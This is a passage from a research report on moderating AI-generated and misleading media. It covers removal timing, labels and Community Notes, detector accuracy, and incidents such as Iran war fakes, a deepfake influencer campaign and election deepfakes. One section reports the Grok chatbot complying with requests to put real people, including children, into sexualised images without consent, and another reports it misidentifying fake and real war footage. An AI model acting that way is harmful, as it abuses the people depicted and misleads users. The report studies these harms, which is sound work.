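Facebook data are closer to the pessimistic view. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) tracked posts by 2,551 US news sources around the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In normal times, the median post that disappeared had been up for 21 hours, and its disappearance prevented 21% of predicted engagement. Six days after the attack, Facebook began removing older posts, and those 1,416 removals prevented less than 1% of predicted engagement. Ofcom's new requirement for crisis plans is meant to avoid that kind of delay.

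*Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by some of the same researchers, similarly estimated that removals prevented 24% to 30% of predicted engagement. According to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025), the data covered 2.6 million posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian from summer 2023, and the median post took three hours to collect half of its engagement. In both studies, the researchers could not tell why a post had disappeared, and some users may have deleted their own posts. Most of the removed posts in the later study were spam, which may spread differently from a convincing fake.

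Viral posts stay active longer than ordinary ones. In the Capitol data, most ordinary posts reached 80% of their lifetime engagement within a day, while viral posts took two days, according to the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy. Late removal therefore prevents a larger share of a viral post's engagement, but moderators have only one extra day to act.

Truong and colleagues point out that most platforms report a median of under 24 hours between receiving a notice and acting on it. Much of the delay must therefore come before anyone flags the content. Ranking the review queue can't shorten that part, because unflagged content isn't in the queue yet.

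Even prompt removal may achieve less than these estimates imply, since people can share something else instead. *If It Looks Like a User* (Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues, 2026) simulated banning the five accounts that spread the most low-quality content. Deleting those accounts' activity from a finished simulation cut the share of low-quality content by 7.5 percentage points. When the simulation continued after the ban, the share fell by only 5.9 points, because the remaining users reshared other low-quality posts. Something similar may have happened on Facebook in 2021. Engagement with anti-vaccine pages returned to its earlier trend after a wave of removals (*Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts*, 2022).

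### Milder actions that can start sooner

Platforms remove posts late partly because removal requires confidence. A milder action can start on weaker evidence, before a post gets most of its views.

| Action | What the platform needs to know early | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the post | That it breaks a rule or the law | All of its remaining audience |
| Keep it out of recommendations until review | That it looks suspicious | Views lost during the wait |
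| Ask people to think before resharing | That it might be misleading | A moment of each sharer's time, and some lost shares |
| Attach a fact-check | What is wrong with the claim | A wrong correction on a true post |
| Label it as AI-generated | That AI made it | Distrust of a real photo |

Fact-checks need more evidence than the other milder options, so they tend to come late. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) examines X's Community Notes, which are corrections that volunteers write and rate. The study compared 6,757 posts that received a note in spring 2023 with weighted averages of similar posts that didn't. After a note appeared, reposts were 46% lower than they would otherwise have been, and views were 13.5% lower. Over a post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.6% and 5.5%, because many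 of the reposts and views came before the note.

Notes that appeared within 12 hours cut a post's total reposts by 25%, while notes that took more than 47 hours cut them by 0.1%. Those late notes were also followed by 14% more new views than expected, perhaps because they drew attention to old posts. Notes had larger effects when their writers complained of altered media, which is encouraging for limiting the spread of synthetic media, although AI-generated posts also have to wait for volunteers to agree on a note. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites two analyses by the same team that reached different results. One found a 61% reduction in spread, and the other found no effect on engagement.

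Platforms can label AI content at upload because labelling requires no judgement about harm, but labels do little to stop harmful posts in particular. *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*, a Science Says summary of research by Carney, Riveros and Tully, reports that AI labels cut likes by 7% to 8% across about a million TikTok posts. That drop also affects harmless posts. For misleading posts, *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research in which labels that only disclosed AI's involvement had little effect on people's intention to engage, while warnings about harm worked better. Labels can also backfire. *Unspectacular Feed* describes another experiment in which people who saw AI labels became more willing to believe false claims illustrated with unlabelled human-made images, and more doubtful of true claims illustrated with AI-labelled images.

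Prompting people before they reshare a post can lower its branching factor. *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) tested such prompts on people who had chosen to share false posts in an experiment, and 66% to 78% still chose to share, depending on the prompt. If the best prompt worked as well in real life, it would lower the branching factor of a post that spreads only through reposts from 0.8 to 0.53, and its expected further reposts from 4 to about 1.1. The effect would be smaller in a recommendation feed. In the earlier example, where reposts contributed only 0.2 of the 0.8, the same prompt would cut expected further views from 10,000 to about 7,500, whereas keeping the post out of recommendations would cut them to 2,500.

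The best test of reduced distribution comes from Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials with 100,000 users each. In the first, in 2022, Nextdoor hid offensive comments only after another user had reported them, and views of such comments fell by 12%. In the second, which began in November 2023, software scored posts and comments almost as soon as people wrote them and hid the worst from the newsfeed. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

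Much of that jump must come from acting sooner, but not all of it. The second trial counted posts as offensive if the software gave them a high score, and used the same score to decide which posts to hide. The 95% therefore shows that the filter hid nearly everything it flagged, including posts it flagged by mistake, and doesn't count offensive posts it missed.

Neither trial found a significant effect on how often people visited, how much they posted or how many adverts they saw, so hiding the posts did little harm to the platform's business. But the researchers randomised readers, not authors, so they didn't measure the effect on people whose harmless posts the filter hid. Hiding posts also didn't reduce how much offensive content people wrote. Removing posts may reduce it more. In a Facebook study cited by Grüning and Katsaros, authors were less likely to post similar comments after the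 platform removed one and told them so, while quietly hiding comments had no such effect.

Whether to hold a post back before review depends on how much would be lost if it turned out to be genuine. Suppose the war video from the example queue has even odds of being fake and a severity of 2, and each view of genuine footage is worth 1. If it would get 200,000 views either way, showing it does an expected 200,000 units of harm and 100,000 of good, so the platform should hold it. The answer would be the same at 200 views, because harm and good shrink in proportion. But if genuine footage would get 390,000 views and a fake only 10,000, showing it does an expected 10,000 units of harm and 195,000 of good, and holding it would be a mistake unless a reviewer could check it almost at once. Held posts would also need a different review queue. A hidden fake does no more harm while it waits, so reviewers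 should start with the posts whose delay would lose the most value if they were genuine.

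## Does AI-generated content spread differently from other misleading content?

A platform can sometimes tell at upload that a file is AI-generated. If AI-generated posts reliably spread further than others, this signal would improve forecasts when they are weakest, before a post has any views. Most of the evidence comes from X, which publishes data from Community Notes, its system of volunteer corrections.

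### How a post gets a note

X shows a note publicly only if enough contributors from different points of view rate it as helpful. As Laprevotte explains in *Needs More Ratings* (2026), the main scoring model predicts each rating, which is 0, 0.5 or 1, from four parts:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The model estimates all of these from the ratings. If a note's support comes mostly from one side, the viewpoint term accounts for most of that support, and the helpfulness score stays low. X publishes a note if its helpfulness is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is near the middle, and it meets some other conditions.

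The model also pulls the helpfulness score towards zero, as if each note started with about nine ratings that gave it no support. Suppose raters score a note 0.6 higher on average than their generosity and viewpoints predict. After nine ratings its helpfulness is 0.6 × 9/18 = 0.30, and after 18 it is 0.6 × 18/27 = 0.40, which is just enough for the note to appear. But contributors mostly rate notes on posts that their feeds show them, so a good note on a post with a small audience may never get enough ratings.

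Contributors wrote 857,256 Community Notes between November 2025 and August 2026, and X published about one in nine. In Laprevotte's reconstruction of the model, 178,783 unpublished notes had high enough ratings for publication but too few ratings.

### A modest lead in views

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 82,076 posts from 2023 to early 2025 that had a published note. They used a language model to identify AI-generated posts from the notes, which often mention that AI made a picture. The model classified 6,024 of the posts (7.3%) as AI-generated. They also used it to label each post's topic, believability and harmfulness.

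| | AI-generated | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| About entertainment | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| About politics | 38.8% | 46.9% |
| About health | 3.8% | 11.2% |
| Low believability | 76.8% | 61.5% |
| Low harmfulness | 38.1% | 27.6% |
| Author's followers, on average | 596,000 | 882,000 |

The AI-generated posts did better despite their authors' smaller followings. The second column below adjusts for the author's followers and account age, the topic, the type of media, the month and several other traits.

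| AI-generated posts got | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| More views | 40% | 12% |
| More reposts | 17% | 16% |
| More likes | 48% | 19% |

Which column a platform should use depends on what its forecast already includes. If the forecast uses the author's followers, the topic and the type of media, learning that AI made a post should raise expected views by only about 12%. A forecast based on early views would gain even less, because those views already reflect whatever makes AI posts popular.

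A 12% difference is small compared with the differences between individual posts, whose reach can vary by a factor of thousands. Accounting for it would mostly reorder posts that already had similar scores.

The harm and believability labels deserve some caution. Drolsbach and colleagues told the language model that every post had been flagged as misleading, which may have made them all seem less believable. Human coders mostly agreed with the labels when they compared pairs of posts. The AI-generated group had a larger share of harmless posts, but about 5% of posts in both groups were labelled highly harmful, and those are the posts a reviewer most needs to find.

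### Real footage with false captions

In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) built a larger dataset called CONVEX. It pairs notes, including some that X never published, with the posts they are about, giving 66,135 pairs for images and 86,131 for videos. They used keywords and a language model to label the posts as miscaptioned (real media with a misleading description), edited or AI-generated. In a check of 600 pairs, the labels matched human judgment 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the category.

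The team counted a post as viral if its likes, reposts and replies together put it in the top 1% for that month. It then divided each category's share of viral posts by its share of all posts. A result of 1 means a category is as common among viral posts as among all posts.

| | Share of images | Viral ratio, images | Share of videos | Viral ratio, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned | 60.2% | 0.91 | 75.6% | 0.97 |
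| Edited | 23.3% | 1.02 | 9.3% | 1.13 |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 1.56 | 12.8% | 1.25 |

About 16 in every 1,000 AI images with a note went viral, compared with 10 in every 1,000 of all images with notes. AI content was still a minority of what went viral. Multiplying AI's share of images and videos with notes by its relative rate of going viral suggests that AI made roughly a quarter of the viral images and a sixth of the viral videos. Miscaptioned media made up over half of the viral images and nearly three-quarters of the viral videos. Similarly, the European Digital Media Observatory's *Monthly Report no. 1* (2026) found that 210 of 1,361 articles by professional fact-checkers, or 15%, dealt with content that AI had created or manipulated.

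The ratio of 1.56 may also overstate the advantage in reach, because it depends heavily on likes. In Drolsbach and colleagues' data, posts had about seven likes for every repost, so likes make up most of the total of likes, reposts and replies. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated posts drew more likes relative to reposts and replies than miscaptioned posts did. Miscaptioned footage seems to start more arguments. But if the feed shows well-liked posts to more people, a model based only on reposts would underestimate how far AI content spreads.

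Volunteers were also slower to respond to AI content. The median AI-generated video got its first note 11.3 hours after posting, compared with 9.1 hours for miscaptioned videos, and the gap for images was similar. By then a typical post on X has had most of its views. But once a post had a note, raters agreed more easily on AI content. They reached a verdict on at least one note for 36% of the AI-generated videos and 30% of the miscaptioned ones.

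### Detectors are falling behind

A platform can use AI origin as a predictor only if it knows which content is AI-generated, and creators often do not disclose this. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, found that about half of the AI-generated videos in their sample of TikTok search results had no label.

Chrysidis and colleagues tested whether software could detect AI-generated images. They used 10,866 AI-generated images from CONVEX, posted between 2023 and 2025, and an equal number of miscaptioned images as examples of real photos. RINE, a specialised detector, caught 75% of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. Gemma 3, a general-purpose model that can read images, fell from 82% to 62%. Both wrongly flagged about 31% of the real photos overall, and this rate stayed fairly steady over time, so by late 2025 RINE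 was flagging AI images only slightly more often than real ones.

The most accurate of the six systems, GPT-5-mini, was right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It caught 55% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 15% of the real ones. If one image in ten is AI-generated, only about 29% of its alerts would be correct. Some of the apparent errors may come from wrong labels in CONVEX. The strongest current models may do better, but the generators have kept improving too.

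False alarms also make it hard to measure how common AI-generated content is. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, used GPT-4o to check images posted about the 2024 US election and classified 12% as AI-generated. GPT-4o did very well on their test images, but a detector with GPT-5-mini's false-alarm rate would flag 15% of images as AI-generated even if none were.

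### Evidence that doesn't depend on notes

Chauhan and colleagues' study of Reddit image posts got near-perfect prediction scores from inputs measured after the posts had finished spreading. It also compared types of content, using one classifier to flag misleading posts and another to flag AI-generated images.

| Flagged as | Average score per post (upvotes) | Average posts per cascade |
|---|---|---|
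| Neither | 6,321 | 2.3 |
| AI-generated only | 1,809 | 5.1 |
| Misleading only | 35,567 | 2.6 |
| Both | 22,991 | 27.0 |

Posts with AI-generated images got fewer upvotes than comparable posts without them, whether or not the posts were misleading. But cascades that were both misleading and AI-generated were by far the largest.

The labelling could produce much of that second result. If a single flagged post put a whole cascade in a category, larger cascades had more chances to be included. With a 10% chance of a false flag on each post, a cascade of two posts would get at least one 19% of the time, and a cascade of 27 posts 94% of the time. The misinformation classifier disagreed with human reviewers on about a fifth of the posts they checked, so false flags were common. The low scores for AI images may also be misleading, because one of the five communities was r/deepfakes, which probably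 has a much smaller audience than r/politics.

Stanusch and colleagues examined the top 30 TikTok search results for hashtags such as #history and #health in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of the results contained AI-generated images or video, and users shared those results about 1.15 times as often as the others. Accounts that had recently posted only AI content posted 121 of the 140 different AI videos. Such accounts may succeed by posting many videos, even if each one spreads no more than other accounts' videos.

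The clearest comparison comes from LinkedIn, although it covers ordinary text posts rather than misleading media. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, scored 995,629 posts for signs of AI writing on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared posts by the same author. Each 0.1 increase in score was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments. If that holds across the whole scale, a fully AI-written post would get about 16% more than a fully human-written one.

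Ten visible features of the posts accounted for 92% of the association between AI assistance and engagement, and what remained was too small to distinguish from zero. For example, AI-assisted posts were longer, had fewer links and more often asked readers to comment, share or follow. A forecasting model that already uses these features might gain almost nothing from a separate AI label.

### Posts that somebody noticed

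The figures from X describe only posts that attracted a note. Drolsbach and colleagues' posts had 168 billion views in total, or about 2 million each, so even the less popular group was far from typical. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) found that contributors tend to check posts from larger accounts. *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that only 6.3% of 2.4 million posts on which X users had asked for a note received the five requests then needed to alert experienced writers. Among the English-language posts that did, 46% still had no note.

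This selection could create a difference in virality where none exists. Suppose AI-generated and miscaptioned posts spread the same way, but contributors don't write a note on an AI joke until it has 12% more views than a miscaptioned war clip would need. Under a power law, the average views of posts above a threshold rise in proportion to the threshold, so the AI posts with notes would average 12% more views. AI content also gets its first note more slowly, which fits this explanation. However, raters agree more readily about AI content, so notes may get published on AI posts with smaller audiences, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

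A second kind of selection affects the finding that AI posts are less believable. Drolsbach and colleagues counted a post as AI-generated only if its note said so. A fake that fooled the note's writer would count as misinformation not made with AI, and a fake that fooled everyone would have no note. The AI-generated group therefore over-represents fakes that people could recognise.

These datasets rarely include some kinds of harmful content. Community Notes correct misleading claims, but a sexual deepfake shared in a private group may not make any claim that a note could correct. We therefore can't infer how harmful such images are from the low average harmfulness of AI posts on X.

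### How much weight to give AI origin

AI origin should get very little weight in predicting how far a post will spread. A platform might raise its forecast by about a tenth before the post has any views, and it should drop the adjustment once it can measure the spread directly. AI origin doesn't help an AI developer predict reach, because everything in its queue is AI-generated. It doesn't help predict how severe the harm will be either, since a mislabelled joke and an intimate deepfake are both AI-generated.

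AI origin mainly affects the probability that a post is harmful, and only when the post claims to show something real. Suppose the war video in the example queue is equally likely to be genuine footage or an AI fake. If GPT-5-mini flags it, the chance that it is fake rises to about 79%, and its expected harm rises by more than half. A flag from RINE, at its late-2025 accuracy, would raise the chance only to 56%. If the file's Content Credentials show that an AI generator made it, the chance is close to 100% and its expected harm nearly doubles.

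Finding that AI did not make the video should lower its score much less. Outside this simplified example, the video could also be real footage of a different war. Most misleading videos in CONVEX were real footage with a false description.

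## How far did past synthetic media incidents reach, and what harm followed?

Reports on the reach of a fake nearly always count views, and platforms define a view loosely. X counts a view when a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, so a person who sees it on a phone and later on a laptop counts twice. TikTok counts a view when a video starts to play, even if the viewer scrolls on a moment later. Neither number shows whether the person paid attention, believed the clip, or saw it only because a friend was mocking it. Views also count the same whether or not the post had a correction attached.

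When researchers add up a clip's views across many posts, they miss the copies they can't find and count a person who sees it in five posts five times. The first error lowers the total and the second raises it, and nobody knows which is larger. The totals can distinguish thousands of views from millions, but they can't show that a clip with 30 million views reached more people than one with 20 million.

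### War videos with tens of millions of views

When Israel and Iran exchanged strikes in June 2025, BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, found AI-generated videos that exaggerated Iran's military power, along with fake clips of damage in Israel. According to its report *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation*, the three most viewed fake videos had over 100 million combined views on several platforms. Other outlets, including BGR in *Israel-Iran Conflict Sees Massive Surge In Fake, AI-Generated Content*, attributed those views to AI videos. The BBC's summary calls the videos only "fake", and fake war clips often come from video games or older conflicts, so AI's share of the views is unclear.

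The best-documented consequence in 2025 was confusion about real images. According to EDMO's *The First AI War*, Iranian fact-checkers expected old footage to circulate after the first Israeli strikes but found none, because people on the ground were posting so much of their own. Instead, people dismissed authentic photos as fake. Some said a photo of a body in the rubble in Tehran came from Syria. AI-generated scenes of a ruined Tel Aviv followed soon after Iran fired back.

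Synthetic media drew more views during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. In the war's first week or so, BBC Verify found AI-generated videos and satellite pictures that together had hundreds of millions of views. One clip showing missiles hitting Tel Aviv appeared in more than 300 posts, which users shared tens of thousands of times. Another, showing Dubai's Burj Khalifa in flames, had tens of millions of views.

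Some of these fakes concerned real events. Iran struck the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet in Bahrain, and real videos showed the attack. The next day the Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, shared a fake satellite image showing far worse damage. Somebody had apparently altered a real picture from February 2025, because three parked vehicles were in exactly the same places in both. Google's detector found the company's watermark in the fake. A reviewer who checked only whether the attack had happened would have approved the image.

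View counts are a poor measure of how many people these fakes fooled, because some viewers may have watched for the spectacle. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that the Belgian broadcaster VRT examined an AI clip of a rocket hitting the Burj Khalifa and found that the smoke looked like a cartoon.

In one documented case, videos of the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln burning at sea were convincing enough that President Trump said he had called his generals to check (Ward, 2026, *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media*). The generals only had to take a phone call, but the same doubt could have done much more harm if they had been slow to answer. The identity of one viewer mattered more here than the size of the audience, and view counts don't distinguish between viewers.

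People also doubted real footage. On 13 March the office of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, released a genuine video, and some users said a sixth finger proved it was AI. Netanyahu released more videos to end rumours of his death, but the rumours persisted. Grok's replies to X users wrongly identified the fake Tel Aviv clip as real and, for hours, a real photo of the bombed school in Minab as an old picture from somewhere else.

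Nobody appears to have measured how many people believed the fakes, or whether anyone fled, panicked or changed their mind about the war because of them. Mahsa Alimardani, an Oxford researcher who specialises in Iran, told the BBC that such videos make it harder to document real evidence, though this is an informed judgement rather than a measurement.

Money explains some of the volume. X pays creators for views, and its head of product said that 99% of the accounts spreading these videos were trying to exploit the scheme. Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher, estimated that X pays $8 to $12 per million views by verified users. At that rate, 30 million qualifying views would earn $240 to $360. A creator would need many hits to make a living, though Graham calls viral AI content "a money printer". In response, X said it would temporarily stop paying creators who posted unlabeled AI videos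 of armed conflict.

### Campaigns of many small posts

*Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) describes a campaign that posted so many videos that few needed to be hits. The operators took footage of real influencers, replaced their voices and redrew their lips so that they seemed to discuss the trade war between the United States and Canada. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, traced 257 TikTok accounts and 36 Instagram accounts by their shared format, captions and typing errors. Between 7 August and 4 November 2026, these accounts posted 3,201 videos that received 22.1 million plays, mostly on TikTok.

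One account took a 21-second clip of the American creator Ashley Hetherington talking about dating and looped it for 200 seconds under a script about tariffs and Alberta's referendum. Another used a single clip of Andrei Jikh for six scripts, including one about Canada's economy collapsing and another about the country building a future without the United States.

The average video had about 6,900 plays. The fake war video in the example queue at the start of this report had a forecast of 200,000 views, so at equal severity and probability it would score 29 times as high as a typical video from this network. But the network's videos together had as many plays as the forecast views of 110 such war videos. A system that scores posts one at a time would leave nearly all of the network's videos unreviewed.

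The campaign also grew, from three active accounts posting two videos a day to 157 posting 108 a day. Models of a single post can't forecast that growth because it came from the operators making more videos, so the useful forecast was about the accounts. Follower counts would have given little warning. The network had about 18 million plays on TikTok but only about 30,500 followers there in Canada and the United States, where most of its followers were. That is nearly 600 plays for each of those followers, so TikTok's recommendations must have supplied most of the audience.

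TikTok put an AI-generated label on only 4% of the videos built on real creators' footage, so a ranking that relied on the label would have missed the other 96%. All the accounts were still active on 11 November.

The documented harms include the theft of real people's faces and the spread of specific falsehoods. The most-played story, an invented "48-hour ultimatum" from Trump, had 5.1 million plays, nearly a quarter of the total. No one has measured whether any of this changed how Canadians voted or felt about the United States. The purpose is also unknown. The accounts had no visible way to make money. Their posting times suggested they were run from East or Southeast Asia, and there were some signs of China.

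NewsGuard's *TikTok deepfakes attack UK prime minister government* (2025) describes 73 TikTok accounts that posted thousands of deepfakes of Keir Starmer announcing policies that did not exist, such as exorbitant new taxes. Some videos passed 500,000 views, and the accounts had nearly a million followers combined. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, concluded that the people running them wanted engagement and money.

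### Modest reach in Ukraine

In August 2026, pro-Kremlin channels on the messaging app Telegram posted deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers appearing to call for surrender and peace talks. NewsGuard counted roughly 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026), which summarises another outlet's report. That is about 0.6% of the Canadian network's plays. In May 2026, an AI-generated Ukrainian soldier who questioned the war drew over 915,000 views on one Facebook page, Euromaidan Press (2026) reported.

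Nobody has documented an effect on Ukrainian morale or on the two lawmakers. The audience also matters more than usual in this case, and the total of 130,000 views doesn't show who watched. The videos probably persuaded few people if most viewers already followed pro-Kremlin channels, but the effect could be serious if Ukrainian soldiers saw them.

### Grok and three million images

Grok made sexualised images in large numbers around New Year 2026. On 31 December 2025 Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and X users began asking the chatbot to undress people in real photos. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

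The best-known estimate of how many were sexual comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. Its method had three steps:

1. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced over 11 days.
2. It used an AI tool to find sexualised images, which it defined as realistic pictures of people in sexual positions, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids. There were 12,995, or 65%, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.
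3. It applied that share to the total, which gave about 3 million.

The same calculation, applied to the 101 sampled images that likely showed children, gives an estimate of about 23,000 such images. The sampling error on the 3 million estimate is only about plus or minus 30,000. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on 101 images, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000.

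The broad definition behind CCDH's estimate is a much bigger problem than sampling error. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its count combines edited photos of real people with images of people Grok invented. It also includes pictures that users requested of themselves, which probably covers Musk's picture of himself in a bikini. The number of sexualised images of real people made without their consent is therefore lower than the estimated three million by an unknown amount.

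The New York Times used one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content in 525,000 of Grok's images, then checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. This is lower than CCDH's estimate, but the two are compatible because CCDH also counted men and children and covered two more days.

A third sample suggests that many of the targets were ordinary people. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of 20,000 images posted up to 1 January. A recognisable public figure appeared in 6% of all the images. When users called on Grok in a reply, they were replying to somebody else's post 97.5% of the time. That figure covers all requests to Grok, not just requests for pictures, but it fits accounts of users having Grok undress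 strangers in pictures.

X limited image requests to paying users on 8 January and the following week banned edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The abuse continued on a smaller scale. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected 2 million public Grok conversations from 19 February to 27 March and analysed about 50,000 in which Grok had produced an image. About 3% of those contained a nonconsensual sexual image of a real person. Of the people targeted, 22.7% were private individuals and 81% appeared to be women.

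The drop from 65% to 3% overstates X's progress, because Fontana and colleagues counted only cases in which Grok complied with a user's request for a sexual image of a real person. Their work also shows why checking by hand matters, since human annotators kept only about 1,500 of the 2,643 conversations that an AI model had flagged. CCDH's broader category is easier to judge, but its result also depended on an AI tool.

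None of these studies counted views, but the harm here doesn't depend much on how many people saw the images. One woman wrote on 5 January that she had not given permission and wanted a picture of herself deleted. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible. Even when X removed a post, the image stayed online at its direct URL.

X's own forecast turned out badly. EU law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, and X had published three annual reports on those risks. Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of them assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. As of early December 2026, the European Commission had not decided its case against X, and a separate EU ban on AI tools that undress people was just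 taking effect.

At the pace of Meta's reviewers in 2021, checking all 4.6 million images as they appeared would have taken about 3,200 people.

### Earlier cases

On 22 May 2023, Twitter accounts shared a picture, probably AI-generated, of smoke beside a building they said was the Pentagon. One account posed as a Bloomberg news feed and had a paid verification badge. The S&P 500 stock index fell by roughly 0.3% and recovered within minutes, once officials had denied there had been an explosion. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the picture caused the dip. Some traders presumably lost money to others, but the lasting harm was small. The picture's total reach is unclear, and it mattered less than how fast the picture reached traders and their software.

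**The Biden robocall.** In January 2024, up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden discouraged them from voting in the primary, according to Calvet-Bademunt of the think tank The Future of Free Speech. That is the number of people called, and some would have hung up. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the street magician who made the recording told reporters it took 20 minutes and cost a dollar.

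The US Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in June 2025. Biden won the primary on write-in votes. Nobody knows how many people stayed home because of the calls. If one recipient in a hundred did, that would be 200 lost votes, too few to show up in the turnout figures. A social media platform's forecast would not have helped, because the calls did not go through a social network.

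In January 2024, users of X shared AI-made sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift. Press reports put one post at over 45 million views in the roughly 17 hours before X removed it. X then blocked searches for Swift's name for several days. The images themselves harmed Swift, and her fame brought the case to the attention of legislators, who cited it in proposing new laws. X could have acted on its own view count, without a forecast, because the count already showed that the post was spreading.

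Donald Trump shared a different set of images in August 2024 to suggest that Swift had endorsed him. Swift responded to them publicly and endorsed his opponent.

### Did deepfakes change elections?

The robocall led many people to expect a wave of election deepfakes in 2024. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED's database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. In Venezuela, for instance, journalists used AI avatars to avoid government reprisals.

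An analysis of 39 deceptive uses of AI estimated that making a similar fake without AI, by hiring a voice actor or video editor, would never have cost more than a few hundred dollars. It also cites a count of known misinformation about the US election in which "cheap fakes", made by ordinary editing or false captions, outnumbered AI content seven to one. It concludes that the supply of fakes was never the constraint, because a fake has to find an audience and mostly finds people who already agree with it.

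Felix Simon and Sacha Altay similarly argue in *Generative AI and elections* that current concerns are "overblown in light of the available evidence". The longer version, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, adds that alarm about AI could itself reduce people's trust in democracy. Calvet-Bademunt cites the Alan Turing Institute, which found no significant evidence that AI had altered results in the British, French and European elections.

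The cost argument is weaker for campaigns than for single fakes. At 200 dollars each, the Canadian network's 3,201 videos would have cost about 640,000 dollars to make by hand, which is a lot for operators with no visible income. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) gives another explanation for the rarity of deepfakes, one that leaves more room for concern. Fakes have to fit what people already find plausible and are paying attention to, so propagandists saved them for short, fast-moving periods, such as a border clash or the media blackout before a vote. Propagandists benefited more from AI's speed and variety, which let troll groups respond to the news sooner and content farms test more messages.

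Deepfakes can also cause harm without changing an election result. Daniel Schiff, a researcher at Purdue University, told PolitiFact that they had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties and cementing misleading impressions of candidates. A shift of a few hundred votes or a slow loss of trust would be hard to detect, even if someone looked for it.

The most careful measurement of reach is *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran a detector over 187,778 image posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit from 24 to 29 April 2025, around the vote on 28 April, and identified 5.9% of the images as AI-generated. In a test, the detector caught 78% of fakes and wrongly flagged under 1% of real images, so the true share was probably a little higher.

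On X, deepfakes made up 7.9% of image posts but got 0.5% of the views, so the average deepfake post got about a seventeenth as many views as the average image post without one. Harmful political deepfakes got 0.1% of the views, but realistic fabrications drew more views than other political deepfakes, except for harmless satire and symbolism.

A week is a short time to look for rare events, though. A few days after the election, X users began posting a deepfake of Mark Carney, the prime minister. DFRLab, a research group that studies online influence, found 18 such posts (*Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X*, 2025). Two of them had about 2.4 million and 1.5 million views. The more viewed post went up on 4 May, five days after Livernoche and colleagues stopped collecting data. DFRLab could not establish the video's total reach on Facebook and Instagram.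 Many of the posts on X carried Community Notes, so some viewers saw the correction along with the fake.

The available figures for the November 2026 US midterms cover money and output better than reach. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-made ads worth over $137 million, compared with $50,000 in 2024, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). One ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards with slogans celebrating terrorism. Advertisers buy their audience, so they know roughly how many people will see an ad before it runs, and a model of how posts spread adds little to that estimate.

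AI content also rose significantly in ordinary US campaign material from 2023 to 2025, and campaigns rarely disclosed it. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) measured this in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* by running detectors over the websites, X posts and emails of 12,977 candidates. Most of the AI content was probably routine writing and illustration, and the data end before the 2026 midterms.

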